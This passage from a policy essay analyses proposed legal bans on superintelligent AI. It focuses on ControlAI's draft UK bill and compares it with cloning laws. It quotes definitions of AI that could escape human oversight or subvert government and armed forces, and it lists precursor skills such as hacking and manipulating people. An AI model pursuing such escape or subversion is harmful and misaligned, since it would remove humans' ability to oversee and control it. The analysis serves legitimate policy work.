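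The proposals don't agree on a definition either. An AI that beat everyone at all but one cognitive task would meet the institute's definition but arguably not the draft treaty's. The American definition is the broadest, because it includes systems that only match people, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It might already cover models on sale today, in which case the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Sobel's separate amendment to a cybersecurity bill would have given ministers an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI. It described superintelligence as systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that a system could upend international stability before it had done so.

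Drafters of cloning laws had the same difficulty with "totipotent", because nobody could safely test for it. They instead banned an earlier step that officials could observe. For AI, the earlier steps include very large training runs, automated research and certain measurable skills. All of these already exist, which answers the critics' objection. But companies are pursuing them, so banning them gives up the political advantage of banning early.

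### A dignity ground or a risk ground

A dignity-based ban on superintelligence would need to specify whose dignity is at stake. The most promising answer is the dignity of the human species. The law could prohibit building a machine able to take over humanity's collective decisions, however well it might make them. Christof Heyns made the same kind of argument against autonomous weapons.

A dignity-based argument for a ban would still apply if a superintelligent system were proven safe. It would also apply despite the enormous benefits that the developer of a safe system would certainly promise.

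A ban founded on the dignity of the human species would lose many present supporters. The institute's statement would let a sufficiently willing public approve superintelligence, which fits dignity as empowerment. Nobody can consent on behalf of the species, so a ban founded on its dignity could not include that condition. Judging by their comments, Bengio and Russell want safety before development and might not sign a permanent ban. States would probably divide too, as they did at the United Nations over what human dignity required of cloning laws, although all of them opposed cloned babies. A government that expects AI to cure diseases could argue that dignity favours building it, as South Korea did for research cloning.

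The dignity argument is also hard to limit to superintelligence. If it is degrading for a machine to govern people, someone will ask why a much simpler program is allowed to decide who receives a welfare payment. That might be a good question, but a drafter who wants a narrow ban would want to avoid litigating it.

Risk should last longer as a ground for banning superintelligence than for banning cloning. Cloning researchers could aim for the defect rate that fertility clinics already accept, but there is no comparable acceptable risk of human extinction. The President's Council argued that the first test of cloning could never be ethical, and this argument is stronger for superintelligence because the first test would put everyone at risk and might be irreversible. Risk is still not a permanent ground for a ban, because developers could point to a long record of controllable systems just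 below the limit, and scientific opinion could shift.

Risk looks like the better main ground for a legislature acting now, because it keeps more of the coalition together and proof of safety seems distant. A risk-based ban can gain some of the durability of a dignity-based one if it stays in place by default, as the National Research Council's panel proposed for cloning. Adding dignity to the preamble, as the Council of Europe did, would give later legislators a reason to keep the law if the safety argument for it weakened, although they would then have fewer allies in defending it.

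### The British bill, step by step

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the most complete draft, though the text MPs eventually consider may differ. ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The draft justifies the ban on grounds of national security and does not use the word "dignity". Sobel told the Commons that Britain could not be "truly sovereign" if it allowed such a threat, according to Out-Law. The draft resembles the American cloning reports that relied on safety, except that it has no expiry date or clause for lifting the ban. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had hoped to do good or had followed a voluntary safety code.

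The definition of superintelligence nevertheless contains something close to a lifting condition. It covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer with strong evidence of safety could argue that its system cannot cause such damage and is therefore legal. Prosecutors would reply that the definition depends on what a system can do, not how it is likely to behave. A court would have to decide which reading is right, as the judges did when the Pro-Life Alliance asked whether a cloned embryo was legally an embryo. A drafter who wants the ban to survive proof of safety should settle this in the text.

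Since nobody can safely test for superintelligence, the draft also restricts three kinds of precursor.

- *Resources.* These must include computing power. Suppliers would have to monitor it, but there is no cap on how much anyone may use.
- *Skills.* The first four are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, all with little human involvement. Work designed to improve one of them materially would count as helping to develop superintelligence.
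- *Accelerants.* The only one named is automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research without human approval at each stage.

These rules give prosecutors something they can measure, but they reach well beyond superintelligence, as Michigan's cloning law reached stem cell research. A British security firm that trained a model to break into networks, to find weaknesses before criminals did, could be committing a crime that carries a life sentence. The draft also has small mistakes. The clause setting the fine for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection, so a company could argue that the offence has no penalty. Parliament could easily correct this, but similar mistakes in the cloning laws lasted long after the bills passed.

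The bill comes early for superintelligence. The closest precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted when prototypes existed but no users depended on them. The bill comes late for precursors such as automated AI research, which is more like autonomous weapons because developers are already pursuing it and believe their rivals are too.

The bill's supporters come from several parties and all ask for the same law, which the American opponents of cloning never did. Stan reports that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service were among those who signed the September letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Sobel's figure of more than 125 parliamentarians counts supporters of ControlAI's call for binding regulation of powerful AI, which does not commit them to this bill. Nobody has yet organised an opposing group as persuasive as the patients who defended research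 cloning, but AI companies could probably find patients who hope that AI will cure them.

The government's opposition is the immediate obstacle, since private members' bills rarely pass without its help. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers are exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Those measures could become the AI equivalent of banning only reproductive cloning, and ControlAI's supporters would have to decide whether to accept them.

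The ban would be an ordinary Act, like Germany's Embryo Protection Act, so a later Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority. A minister could also loosen the precautions required of developers without a new Act, because these would be set out in regulations, and amendments to them would take effect unless Parliament voted them down. Adding a new skill to the list of precursors would need Parliament's approval first. It would therefore be easier to weaken the precautions than to extend the list, and anyone trying to entrench the ban would want the opposite.

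Enforcement is the strongest part of the draft. The government could require large suppliers of computing power to record each customer's identity, usage and, as far as the supplier knows, purpose. All suppliers would have to report suspicions of illegal use. This resembles Israel's use of insurers to police organ purchases, because it puts duties on a few businesses that keep records. But the incentives differ. Israeli insurers saved money by refusing to pay for illegal transplants, whereas a data centre that enforces the ban loses a customer. Some AI developers also own their data centres.

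Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without letting the company watch, a power that the laser protocol lacks. Convicted companies would pay up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of the models. Judges would have to consider how senior an offender was. The bill would also require protection for whistleblowers, including immunity from prosecution in some cases. This is sensible because kidney sellers rarely report brokers for fear of prison, and junior researchers who discover that their project is meant to build superintelligence could have the same fear.

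The ban is weakest against movement abroad. Activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence, so a company could move its training runs and research staff to another country, as Preventive has considered doing with embryo editing. Italy tried to close this gap for surrogacy and has apparently convicted no one, but the gap matters far more for superintelligence. An Italian couple's trip to Ukraine does not undermine what the law does for women in Italy, whereas a superintelligence built in another country could threaten Britain as much as one built in London. Travel therefore cannot be a harmless outlet for people who want to do what this ban forbids.

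The government has used this argument against Sobel's emergency shutdown power. *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's repost of a BBC report, says ministers thought blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. ControlAI partly agrees. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a domestic ban on data centres as "unilateral disarmament" because they have many other uses, but supports unilateral bans on superintelligence itself. The draft follows this distinction for computing power, which it only monitors. But it would forbid automated AI research in Britain while other countries continued it, which looks like the kind of one-sided sacrifice ControlAI opposes.

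The draft bill would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide agreement, with inspections and measures to induce other states to join. Ministers would also have to convene an international meeting every six months. Sobel admits that the bill may not deliver a treaty on its own, but hopes that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue one. The cloning negotiations suggest that the treaty should cover only what everyone already opposes. Those negotiations failed partly because the countries able to clone refused a broad ban. Few countries could build superintelligence, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate but a single refusal more damaging.

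The draft makes no exceptions for research, and "research for other purposes" would be no defence. It would also bind the government's own departments and armed forces. Inspectors could operate a suspect system, but the draft does not expressly exempt them from the offence of operating a superintelligence. A court would probably imply an exemption. The draft is closer in strictness to the Swiss ban on cloning than to Britain's system of embryo licences.

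People would still request exceptions. The first requests might come from security agencies that want to study a dangerous system to learn how to defend against one, or from medical researchers who need slightly more capable AI to work on a fatal disease. The peers who admire Warnock would presumably refer such requests to a licensing body and set a limit that anyone can check. The closest equivalent to the 14-day limit on embryo research is a limit on computing power, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount, so a fixed limit would gradually permit more than Parliament intended. Under ControlAI's draft, nobody would have the power to license superintelligence research, so applicants would have to persuade Parliament to amend the Act.
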